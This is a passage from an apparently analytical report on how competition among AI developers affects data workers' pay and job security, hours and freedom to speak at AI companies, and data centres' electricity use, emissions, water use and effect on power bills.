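*Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* (Nothias, 2026) describes two lawsuits over moderation work for Facebook. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union-busting. Sama called the allegations "inaccurate and disappointing". In January 2023, Sama announced that it would close its moderation centre. That March, 183 moderators sued, alleging that they had been unlawfully dismissed and that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

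Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it, because it had no base in the country and did not employ the moderators. The courts disagreed:

- In February 2023 a judge kept Meta in Motaung's case, partly because it earned advertising revenue in Kenya.
- In June 2023 a judge ordered Sama to keep paying the moderators and Meta to provide psychiatric care. The court also found that Meta was their "true employer", partly because they used its software.
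- In August 2023 the two sides agreed to mediation, which failed. The court refused that December to hold Meta in contempt.
- In September 2024 the Court of Appeal let both cases go ahead.

The labour court postponed a ruling in the moderators' case in February 2026, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*. It ruled in favour of 187 former moderators in late April, according to an allAfrica summary in Ground News' *Kenya* (2026). It is unclear whether they have received any money. In November The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, was still calling for compensation, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026). Another 30 former moderators have sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million per moderator, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

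These lawsuits could make developers responsible for how their contractors treat people, but they provide little evidence about the AI race. Meta announced the Nairobi centre in February 2019, nearly four years before the launch of ChatGPT, and the workers there were moderating a social network. The low pay also has an older explanation. Sama's founder, Leila Janah, who died in 2020, argued that paying far more than local employers did would "distort local labor markets", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

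A more recent dispute at Sama does concern AI. In February 2026 its workers told two Swedish newspapers that, while helping to train Meta's AI, they had seen smart-glasses recordings of people using the toilet and having sex. Less than two months later Meta ended the contract, according to MyJoyOnline, citing a BBC report. Meta said Sama had not met its standards, which Sama denied. A Kenyan workers' organisation said Meta was punishing the staff for speaking out. Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 people, most of whom worked on that contract, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*.

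None of these explanations involves a rival developer, but the case shows how exposed data workers are to a single client's decision.

### Hiring and firing Google's raters

The work of Google's raters is more clearly connected to the race. GlobalLogic's first 25 super raters started in May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's launch. By that summer the company was hiring up to 20 people a week, and it brought in staffing firms when that wasn't enough. Raters at two other contractors, Appen and Accenture, described having to review answers from Google's chatbot Bard at great speed for as little as $14 an hour. They told Bloomberg that the pace had become more frantic as the companies' "AI arms race" went on, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

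GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of workers in early 2025, and the number of raters fell from 1,800 in January to about 1,400 by May. More than 200 contractors, mostly at GlobalLogic, lost their jobs later that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* (2025), citing WIRED. Some heard that their project was in a "ramp-down".

Many of the workers suspected retaliation instead. In January 2025 Ricardo Levario, a super rater, and other union members had sent their colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later GlobalLogic banned workers from using its social channels during working hours. Levario complained to Hitachi, and GlobalLogic fired him the morning its head of human resources replied. He told Fortune (2025) that the company intimidated or fired people who asked for better conditions. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer, and Google said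 Hitachi was responsible as the employer.

Retaliation could explain Levario's dismissal from GlobalLogic better than it explains the loss of hundreds of jobs. Google was reportedly developing an AI model to rate answers, and xAI dismissed more than 500 annotators at about the same time, saying that it wanted more specialists. A developer racing to keep up may change its training methods quickly and drop workers it no longer needs. A monopolist would probably replace expensive human raters too, but it could do so more slowly.

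The raters also had strict time limits. In the American survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an average time for each task, and more than half of those said this time was often too short to do the task accurately. A worker on Google projects recalled a manager warning, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job", and explaining that they did not have the project yet.

This remark is the survey's most direct evidence of competition, although it is one worker's recollection. Contractors were competing for Google's business, and Google could have made them bid against one another even if it had no rivals in AI. A race among developers would increase the pressure if it led Google to demand faster work, but the remark doesn't show that it did.

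Rushed work can also make the data worse. In late 2024 Google stopped encouraging raters to skip specialised answers they weren't qualified to judge, and told them to rate the parts they understood. Andrew Lauzon, a super rater, said the instructions were to ask Google's model, Gemini, instead of spending an hour on research, because "they wanted to get as many data points in". If that was common, Google was partly relying on Gemini to rate Gemini's answers. Poor conditions for raters could therefore make a model less safe as well as harm the people who train it.

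### Cancelled projects and unnamed clients

Projects can also end without explanation. 凤凰网 describes Katya (a pseudonym), a writer who lost her content-marketing work to AI and took a job training AI at Mercor. Several hundred people on her project were writing sample questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria for a company that managers called only "the client". The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. She had been counting on the money for the deposit on a flat.

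Mercor soon offered her another project. The introductory video call was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she was due to sign the contract. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

Nobody told Katya why the project ended. Sudden cancellations, secrecy and weekend starts are what we would expect if developers were rushing to match one another, and the client had a competitive reason to hide its name, since a rival could infer from the questions it was buying what its next model would be good at. But the client might also have run out of money or got all the data it needed, and a company might hide its name to avoid complaints from workers. Developers could settle this by telling contractors why they cancelled a project, even months later.

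Rivalry between AI developers may have contributed to job cuts at Scale AI. Meta paid almost $15 billion for 49% of the company in 2025 and hired its chief executive. Scale then cut more than 200 staff. Meta's competitors would have had an obvious reason to take their business elsewhere, because a contractor can see what its clients are teaching their models. But Scale might have cut the jobs anyway, as demand moved from general annotators to specialists.

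Workers on Scale's platform Outlier described some older problems of gig work. One had two hours to make a model misbehave and would earn nothing if the attempt failed. Another was suspended without pay for three months until a friendly manager intervened. That worker concluded that an automated system had flagged the account by mistake.

### Better pay for scarce experts

Competition has probably made some data work much better paid. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reports that platforms such as Mercor recruit professionals at $100 an hour or more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, nearly 27 times the median wage in the American survey.

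These are advertised rates, and a lawyer who gets five hours of work a month at $400 an hour earns $24,000 a year, little more than the median rater does. Even a developer with no competitors would have to pay lawyers well to draw them away from their clients, but several developers bidding for the same lawyers should push the rate higher.

A degree does not guarantee higher pay. A biologist with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company had recruited specialists, then given almost everyone the same work. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), workers at the expert end of the AI training market include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and new graduates who can't find other jobs. Developers competing for these workers may therefore not need to offer much.

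### Why some workers want these jobs

Katya enjoyed her first project and thought it paid well. Many people in the American survey wanted to stay in their jobs if pay and conditions improved. They could work at home and choose their hours, which mattered to parents, carers and people in poor health. A third of respondents had a disability. One rater moved to online work after catching COVID three times in a campus job, and a mother at Telus could work while her daughter napped.

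The Kenyan moderators also sued over losing their jobs, which suggests that many had no better alternative nearby. Some were migrants who risked losing the right to stay in Kenya. But a job can be unsafe even if workers prefer it to unemployment, and people can't make a good choice if the employer hides what they will have to watch, as Motaung alleges Sama did in its job advertisement.

### What higher pay would cost

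Better pay for raters would cost a developer very little compared with other spending in the AI race. A union organiser told Fraizer that Google might rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at its contractors. If each worked the median 29 hours a week, raises of $10 an hour would total about $181 million a year. If contractors and staffing firms kept the same shares as in the example above, Google would have to pay about $407 million, less than 3% of what Meta paid for its stake in Scale.

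Fear of losing the race is a poor explanation for raters' $15 wage, since the same company might pay far more for a single researcher. Raters earn little mainly because contractors can easily replace them and developers don't have to answer for their conditions. The race better explains why their work is rushed, since a few weeks can matter a great deal to a developer.

A contractor is less able than Google to raise workers' pay, because a cheaper bidder could take its contract if it raised pay alone. This puts the contractor in much the same position as Alder when Birch hurries its tests. Google could solve this problem without other developers' agreement by requiring every bidder to pay the same minimum wage and to pay for waiting time.

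## Hours, pressure and freedom to speak inside AI companies

AI developers' own engineers and researchers earn far more than data workers, and rival companies want to hire them. But they may still lose time, health and the freedom to warn people about what they see at work.

### The 996 schedule

Much of the reporting on hours at AI companies concerns "996", a 72-hour week of 9am to 9pm, six days a week. The schedule began at Chinese technology companies in the 2010s, and China barred employers from requiring it in 2021, according to Entrepreneur's *What Is 996*.

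Some American AI start-ups now openly ask for similar hours. Fortune (2025) reports that Rilla, a New York company, told applicants to expect about 70 hours a week in the office, and that its head of growth said nearly all of its 80 staff worked 996. Cognition, which makes AI tools for programmers, required 80 hours a week from new employees, according to a leaked email quoted by Entrepreneur. The Rilla job paid an estimated $200,000 to $300,000 a year. At 70 hours a week, that is $55 to $82 an hour, roughly four to five times the median American data worker's hourly pay.

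Top researchers and executives at the biggest AI developers regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week, the Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025. Such hours are probably limited to a small group of experts in great demand, some of whom earn millions, as Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) says, although the headline of PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams* extends them to whole teams. The best evidence about ordinary staff is a remark by Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who told Google's AI unit that 60 hours a week was "the sweet spot of productivity", according to The Pragmatic Engineer. His remark was advice and doesn't show how many people followed it.

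### Job advertisements and Saturday lunches

Two attempts have been made to count long hours without interviews. In one, *The 996 Question*, the job board Fast AI Startup Jobs searched 28,406 advertisements from AI start-ups in August 2026 for explicit mentions of long hours, weekend work or an unusually intense pace. It found them in 4.7% of the advertisements, and just 14 companies had posted more than half of that 4.7%.

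A company can demand long hours without advertising them. A year after the leaked email, Cognition mentioned long hours in only 31% of its job advertisements. The count can also overstate how many jobs require long hours, because it included advertisements that said only "expect an intense pace", and those jobs may have normal hours.

The same data allow a rough test of whether the race to build AI models is the cause. If it is, companies working on language models and generative AI should mention long hours most often.

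| Kind of start-up | Advertisements mentioning long hours or an intense pace |
|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | 7.5% |
| Healthcare | 6.6% |
| Financial technology | 3.5% |
| Language models and generative AI | 2.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 0.7% |

The model builders are below the average. The figure for infrastructure depends heavily on one company, FluidStack, and falls to 3.0% without it. These figures are only mild evidence against the race as the main cause, since the companies may differ more in what they write down than in how long people work.

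The other count comes from Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards. *Our data shows San Francisco tech workers are working Saturdays* (2025) compared when businesses paid for restaurant meals and takeaways in January to August 2025 with the same months of 2024. In San Francisco, a larger share of these purchases fell between noon and midnight on Saturdays. Ramp had seen no such rise in earlier years, and the rise in New York was about a quarter as large. The date and place fit the AI boom, but the rise also appeared at San Francisco companies outside the software industry. Meal receipts also can't show how long anyone worked or whether a manager had asked them to.

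### Strain and its causes

About 6,000 technology workers took part in Segal and Rachitsky's yearly survey, *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (2026). The share with at least moderate burnout rose from 44.7% to 54.7% in a year, according to 虎嗅网's *科技从业者情绪调查* (2026), a Chinese summary of the results. Few respondents are likely to work for frontier developers, and their biggest worry was having to do more work for the same pay now that AI had made them faster. Employers could demand that even if only one company sold AI. Burnout was also worse at large companies than at small ones, so start-ups with 996 schedules are unlikely to explain the increase.

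The evidence from inside AI companies consists of individual cases. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, announced in July 2026 that she would step down because of prolonged stress and poor health. She said she could no longer keep up with the pace of a start-up, according to 凤凰网. The outlet also mentions two executives who left full-time roles at OpenAI and xAI because of illness. One had a chronic heart-rate disorder and the other had Lyme disease, which their jobs may not have caused.

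Some of the strain comes from the subject itself. According to the Korean newspaper ETNews (2026), the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that several employees of Britain's AI Security Institute had struggled with their mental health and some had taken leave. The institute sells nothing, but its staff have to work to companies' release dates, so the race may affect them indirectly.

Long hours can become a safety problem as well as a personal one. Slashdot's *Some Startups Are Demanding 12-Hour Days, Six Days a Week from Workers* mentions a British study that found working more than 60 hours a week could reduce total output and slow thinking. Anthropic has warned of a similar danger from code changes made on compressed schedules.

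### How a company can keep its staff quiet

Employees know things that outsiders would struggle to find out, such as whether a test used the right version of a model or whether a manager overruled a warning. Companies can discourage employees from speaking in several ways.

- **Confidentiality rules** forbid staff to reveal private information.
- **Non-disparagement terms** forbid them to criticise the company, even if they reveal nothing secret.
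- **Equity**, meaning shares or similar rights, can make up much of an employee's pay. If the company can cancel it, criticism becomes very expensive. A race can raise that price by making the shares more valuable.

Small changes in employees' willingness to speak can greatly affect whether a fault gets reported. If ten employees know about a serious fault and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 65%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 2%, the chance of any report falls to 18%. This assumes they decide independently, but colleagues watch what happens to one another, so a single punishment could silence all ten.

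In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and to keep the agreement itself secret. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign even though the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Within days of the report, Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. But the threat could have worked without OpenAI carrying it out, because people who feared losing their equity had already signed the terms.

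Meta has gone further and enforced such an agreement. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but undermined by this enforcement and by "other suppression of dissent". In the best-known case, Meta persuaded an arbitrator in March 2025 to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, from promoting her memoir about the company. The AI race is a poor explanation for the agreement or for Meta's decision to enforce it, because she left in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and the book is mainly about social media.

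### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press story in ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI gave no details of what they had done and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

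The researchers disagreed. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

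Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a confidentiality rule because he thinks an evaluator needs the information, and a company might enforce the rule more strictly against an employee who has been a nuisance. It would help to know how OpenAI has treated employees who mishandled similar information for reasons unrelated to safety. The company could also let an independent reviewer examine its investigation and publish a conclusion without revealing confidential information.

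Whatever the reason, the three feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. This matters for outside testing too, since evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look. METR still published weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring later that month, but the dismissals may have made employees more careful about what they tell METR.

### What California law protects

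California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing covered employees who report certain problems to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, and from using contracts to prevent those reports. According to FindLaw, the law protects reports of a violation of its transparency rules or of a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage.

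Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. An employee who reports a concern gets monthly updates on the investigation, and officers and directors get quarterly summaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). An employee who sues successfully can recover legal fees.

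Here is how the protections would probably apply to a safety researcher in several situations.

| What the researcher reports | To whom | Does SB 53 protect the report? |
|---|---|---|
| Good reason to think a model could help someone kill hundreds of people | Attorney general | Yes |
| The company has broken its published safety framework | A manager | Yes, because the law requires large developers to follow their frameworks |
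| A week of testing was too short, but the company had promised no more and the danger is unclear | Attorney general | Probably not |
| Any of these | A journalist, or an evaluator such as METR | No |

The second row makes the wording of safety frameworks newly important. If a company removes a promise from its framework, employees can no longer report a breach of that promise as a violation of the framework.

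Even if Korbak's account is right, SB 53 would probably not cover his conversations with METR (see the last row), because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI.

Before SB 53, California protected employees in every industry who reported violations of the law to the government or their superiors, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. The new law therefore mainly adds protection for reporting dangers that may be legal. But it protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who noticed a danger while working on something else might not be covered. Legislators also removed contractors from the protections, according to the California Assembly, and this excludes most data workers. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*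 argues that such limits could discourage employees with reasonable concerns from coming forward.

Companies can promise more than the law requires. In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy that explains how staff can raise concerns and says they may go to government agencies. The same month, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. That promise covers speaking to journalists, which SB 53 does not. The Future of Life Institute urged Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to adopt and publicise whistleblower policies. But as Meta's case suggests, a good policy is weak evidence that employees can safely use it.

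### Rivals as a threat and as a way out

Competition is more clearly linked to long hours than to restrictions on speech. Joshua Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, said in a Wall Street Journal article carried by Magzter that "we're basically trying to speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years". According to The Pragmatic Engineer, many people in the industry also believe that the first company to reach AGI will leave most others with no chance, a belief that gives them a strong reason to work weekends. But Batson also called the work the most interesting scientific question in the world, and some researchers would probably work very long hours even without a rival. Axios also points to a weak job market, which makes it easier for employers to demand more.

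Rivalry gives companies an extra reason to enforce confidentiality, because staff can take what they know to a competitor. The Information reported that Noam Shazeer, whose research helped make today's language models possible, moved from Google to OpenAI in June 2026. Non-disparagement terms are harder to blame on the race, because criticism that reveals no secrets gives rivals no technical help, and a company without rivals would also dislike bad publicity.

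The same competition for talent protects some employees who speak out. If there were only one developer, a researcher who fell out with it would have nowhere comparable to go. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just dismissed. He was back within days, because a rival was ready to hire them all. However, the employees used their power to restore a chief executive, not to demand more safety testing.

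Staff have also criticised the race itself. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that both it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk in the following days, helped by company leaders' own calls for a slowdown. One employee can evidently make a difference by leaving, but a job offer from a rival is little use to someone who objects to the race, and a researcher who leaves can no longer see what the company does next.

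## Measured electricity use, emissions and water

Unlike employees who object to the AI race and can resign, people who share a power grid or a river with a data centre can't easily leave. Their losses depend on how much electricity and water data centres use, and only part of that use comes from the race.

### Estimating electricity use

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024 and 1.5% of the world's electricity. It expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, a 3% share.

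Much of this electricity use has nothing to do with AI, since data centres also run websites, video services and company records. But consumption at AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) reports that the agency expects it to triple between 2025 and 2030, while consumption at conventional data centres grows by 40%. Combined with the IEA's totals for 2025 and 2030, these projected growth rates imply that AI-focused centres used about 170 TWh in 2025, roughly a third of the data-centre total and 0.5% of the world's electricity.

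Data centres use a larger share of electricity in the United States. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2026) estimates that data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. It projects 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8%, with a range from 521 to 843 TWh. AI servers would use 55% of the 2030 total. Data centres would account for about a third of the growth in American electricity use between 2024 and 2030.

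These figures are estimates rather than totals of meter readings. Smith and colleagues use server sales and an assumed lifetime, five years for AI servers, to estimate how many servers are running. They multiply that number by the average power each server draws, then add cooling and other overheads.

If an AI server draws 8 kilowatts when working and 2 when idle, and works 20% of the time, it draws 3.2 kilowatts on average. With 14% added for overheads, it uses about 32,000 kilowatt-hours a year. If it works 30% of the time and draws 3 kilowatts when idle, the average rises to 4.5 kilowatts, which raises the estimate for the same server by 41%. When the researchers made a similar change for the whole country, their 2030 figure rose from 649 to 782 TWh.

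They had almost no measurements of how busy AI servers are, and the experts they consulted disagreed about idle power. The IEA used a broadly similar method in 2025 but projected about 430 TWh for the United States in 2030, a third less. Companies could narrow these ranges by publishing more, but the frontier developers in the 2025 transparency index disclosed almost nothing about computing power.

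### One data centre, several totals

Emissions are harder to compare than electricity use because companies can use two methods to count the emissions from the power they buy. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based method gives a company credit for clean power it buys under contract, often through certificates that each stand for one megawatt-hour (MWh).

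A hypothetical data centre uses 1 million MWh a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh. Its owner has bought certificates for 900,000 MWh from a solar farm.

| Method | Electricity counted at the grid's average | Emissions in tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 1,000,000 MWh | 400,000 |
| Market-based, over the whole year | 100,000 MWh | 40,000 |
| Market-based, hour by hour | 600,000 MWh | 240,000 |

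The last row assumes that the data centre can use only 400,000 MWh of the solar power when it is generated, because the servers also run at night. The power stations burn the same amount of fuel in all three rows.

Electricity-related emissions at Alphabet, Google's parent company, were 15.1 million tonnes in 2025 by the location-based method and 2.8 million by the market-based one, according to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*. In North America the figures were 11.7 million and 0.8 million. In Asia and the Pacific they were 2.2 million and 1.9 million, so clean-power purchases lowered the total much less there.

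A campaigner quoted by Computer Weekly argued that Google's use of market-based figures served to "obscure real emissions". The location-based figure does better show how much electricity a company takes from a dirty grid, but it gives no credit for paying for a new wind farm on another grid. The market-based method can give full credit for certificates from an old dam that would have run anyway. Ernst & Young notes that outside Europe, two customers may also count the same clean power. Neither method measures whether a purchase led someone to build a clean power plant, which would benefit the climate.

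### What four companies reported

In 2026, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all reported double-digit rises in emissions. The figures below use the market-based method for electricity and cover 2025, except Microsoft's, which cover the fiscal year that ended in June 2025.

| | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions in millions of tonnes | 18.8 (Alphabet) | 20.3 | 80.9 |
| Change in a year | +18% | +25% | +16% |
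| Change since the baseline year | – | +58% since 2020 | +58% since 2019 |
| Change in electricity use in a year | +37% | +24% | – |
| Climate pledge | Half the 2019 level by 2030 | Carbon negative by 2030 | Net zero by 2040 |

Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) gives Google's yearly changes, and DW reports its pledge. The total Google counts towards the pledge is smaller than Alphabet's because it leaves out some food and other purchases, according to ESG Dive. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft struggles to fulfill its 2030 sustainability promise amid carbon-heavy AI expansions* gives Microsoft's total, and Trellis' *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap* gives its electricity use.

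More than half of the increase in Microsoft's footprint probably comes from a change in accounting. Microsoft executives Smith and Nakagawa (2026) explain in *Responsibly building the AI future* that the company paused its use of certificates from existing power plants. Its market-based emissions from electricity then rose tenfold, according to S&P Global (2026). Judging by their share of the total, they rose from about 0.3 to 2.6 million tonnes, while Microsoft's whole footprint grew by 4.1 million. Without that rise, the footprint would have grown by roughly 11% instead of 25%. The certificates had probably made Microsoft's earlier emissions look too low, and Smith and Nakagawa expect the money spent on them to do more good in new power projects.

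Amazon's breakdown of its emissions is a better guide to AI than its total, which includes deliveries and warehouses. According to Amazon, emissions from its direct operations, mainly deliveries, rose by 2%. Emissions from capital goods, which include new buildings and equipment, rose by 43%, accounting for almost half of the total increase. Google's rise also came largely from the manufacture of chips and servers. On market-based figures, then, the companies' emissions are growing more because of new buildings and equipment than because of the electricity they use.

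Meta aims for net zero emissions across its supply chain in 2030, according to its *2025 Sustainability Report*. Investors who want Meta to explain how it will meet that goal say emissions from its data centres' energy use have risen 223% since 2019, according to PRI's *Report or address data center climate goals at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. The investors were campaigning for a change in policy, and their figure isn't comparable with those in the table because it covers only part of Meta's emissions.

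### Pledges under strain

Google, Microsoft and Amazon still hold to their main climate pledges, though Google says its goals are getting harder to reach. Its sustainability chief, Kate Brandt, said its AI construction was "accelerating faster than the grid is decarbonizing", according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals "Getting Harder"*.

In May 2026, people familiar with the matter said Microsoft was discussing whether to delay or abandon its 2030 target of matching its electricity use with renewable power every hour. They said it wanted to remove hurdles that could hold it back in the race to power data centres, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft in Talks to Ax Energy Pledge Amid Data Center Boom* (2026). *Microsoft May Abandon Its Clean Energy Powered Data Centre Targets* (Marsh and Ford, 2026) reported that Microsoft had made no final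 decision and that a spokesperson said only that it was looking for ways to keep its annual target.

Dropping the hourly target would save a lot of money and trouble. In the example, the data centre's owner could meet an annual target by buying another 100,000 MWh of solar certificates, but to meet an hourly target it would have to find 600,000 MWh of clean power for the hours when the solar farm produces too little. If the anonymous sources are right, this is the clearest case among these companies of competition weakening an environmental promise.

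Microsoft and Amazon have also begun to talk about "carbon-free" power instead of the "renewable" power in their earlier targets. The new term includes nuclear power, and Microsoft's definition also allows fossil fuels if the plant captures all of its carbon. This makes the targets easier to meet but not necessarily worse for the climate.

### Air and water

Gas turbines at data centres emit nitrogen oxides and fine particles as well as carbon dioxide. In a letter to Meta about two of its projects, published by the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, critics warned of asthma, heart attacks and cancer among neighbours but gave no measurements of these harms. Measuring them requires monitors near the site and a record of the turbines' emissions. People have argued over these measurements most in Memphis.

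Water use also does harm locally. Alphabet withdrew 14.7 billion gallons in 2025 and returned 3.8 billion. It consumed the other 10.9 billion, 34% more than in 2024, partly by letting water evaporate to cool its equipment.

Companies try to offset their water use by paying for projects that replenish water, such as repairing leaking pipes or restoring wetlands. Google's projects replaced 78% of the fresh water it consumed in 2025, according to its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026). Its target is 120%, according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*. Amazon reports that it is 75% of the way to returning more water than its data centres use. Microsoft restored about 3.7 billion gallons, the first time it restored more than it withdrew.

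These totals can hide a local shortage. If a company takes 100 million gallons from a dry valley and restores 120 million in a wet one, it has replenished 120% of what it took, but the dry valley is still 100 million gallons short. Smith and Nakagawa accept that global replenishment is not enough and promise more projects in the places where Microsoft takes water. Microsoft has also started publishing withdrawals for each site, which should let residents check how much it takes locally. In February 2026, communities in Johor, a Malaysian state with many data centres, protested about the centres' water use, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

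### Electricity bills

A new data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' electricity bills. Suppose a grid has spare power and fixed costs of $1 billion a year. If customers use 10 million MWh a year, each MWh has to cover $100 of those costs. If a data centre adds 2.5 million MWh, that falls to $80. The IEA compares this to an airline that can lower its average fare because its planes are full.

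The effect reverses when power is scarce. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states and Washington, DC. In its capacity auctions, power plants bid for payments to be available when demand is highest. The bid from the last plant needed generally sets the price for all of them. The invented figures below show what can happen when data centres add 5% to the capacity a region needs.

| | Without new data centres | With new data centres |
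|---|---|---|
| Capacity needed | 100,000 MW | 105,000 MW |
| Price per MW for the year | $40,000 | $70,000 |
| Paid by the data centres | – | $0.35 billion |
| Paid by everyone else | $4 billion | $7 billion |

The data centres pay the full price for their own capacity, yet other customers pay $3 billion more. To calculate the data centres' share of an auction's cost this way, an analyst has to estimate what the price would have been without them, which depends heavily on how expensive the next power plants are. Higher prices should eventually attract new plants and bring prices back down, but plants and power lines take years to build, longer than data centres do.

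Amazon cites a study it commissioned, which found that its American data centres pay their full electricity costs without raising other customers' bills. But as the table shows, paying those costs in full is not enough to protect other customers. A company may also request a larger grid connection than it needs. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use around 50% of their connection capacity on average. If a utility builds for the full request, other customers may have to pay for the unused part, unless regulators charge the data centre for it.

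### What the race adds to demand

Most of the growth in electricity use would probably have happened without a race. Major AI providers reported that their active users tripled and their revenue grew fivefold in a year, according to the IEA. A monopolist would also need many data centres to serve those users. It would probably charge more and so have fewer users, but I doubt that saving electricity by making AI expensive would be a benefit.

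Rival developers each train their own models, often to do much the same things. Training took about 35% of AI servers' electricity in 2024, and Smith and colleagues expect about 20% in 2030, as more of the work goes into answering users. If five developers did equal amounts of training and a single company would do only a fifth of the total, removing the duplication would cut AI servers' electricity use by 28% at the 2024 share and 16% at the 2030 share. These estimates are generous, because rivals' models differ in useful ways and a monopolist might use some of the saved electricity to train a bigger model.

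Fear of running short could also make companies build before they have enough customers. Servers that answer users already spend much of their time idle, because a company needs enough of them for its busiest hours. If Alder's customers were busiest in the morning and Birch's in the evening, one company serving both groups could manage with fewer servers than the two rivals need, but many people use AI during the same working day, which would reduce the saving. Idle servers still draw power, and manufacturing them has already caused emissions. Amazon's 43% rise in emissions from capital goods is consistent with both building ahead of need and building to meet demand. Figures on how much of each new data centre stands empty could help to tell the two apart.

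The choice of gas is easier to connect to the race. American developers had 47 gigawatts of gas power planned or under way at data-centre sites, according to Kauf. The IEA attributes these projects to slow grid connections. Suppose on-site gas costs $100 million more than waiting two years for the grid. A monopolist would wait if it expected to keep most of its customers and so might lose only $60 million by waiting. A company that expected to lose $150 million because its customers would move to a rival would choose gas.

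On-site gas power may save companies less time than they hope. Turbines are in short supply, and the IEA calculates that a site with no grid connection needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, to keep running when a turbine fails. About a fifth of the American projects had started clearing land or building. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres worldwide by 2030, so many of the planned projects may never be built.

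### Efficiency and clean power

The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, according to the IEA. If simple AI queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 1% of data centres' electricity. But generating a video or running an AI agent on a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple answer. If the energy per simple answer fell to a tenth, but a user replaced each simple query with an agent task that needs 500 times as much, that user's consumption would still rise fiftyfold.

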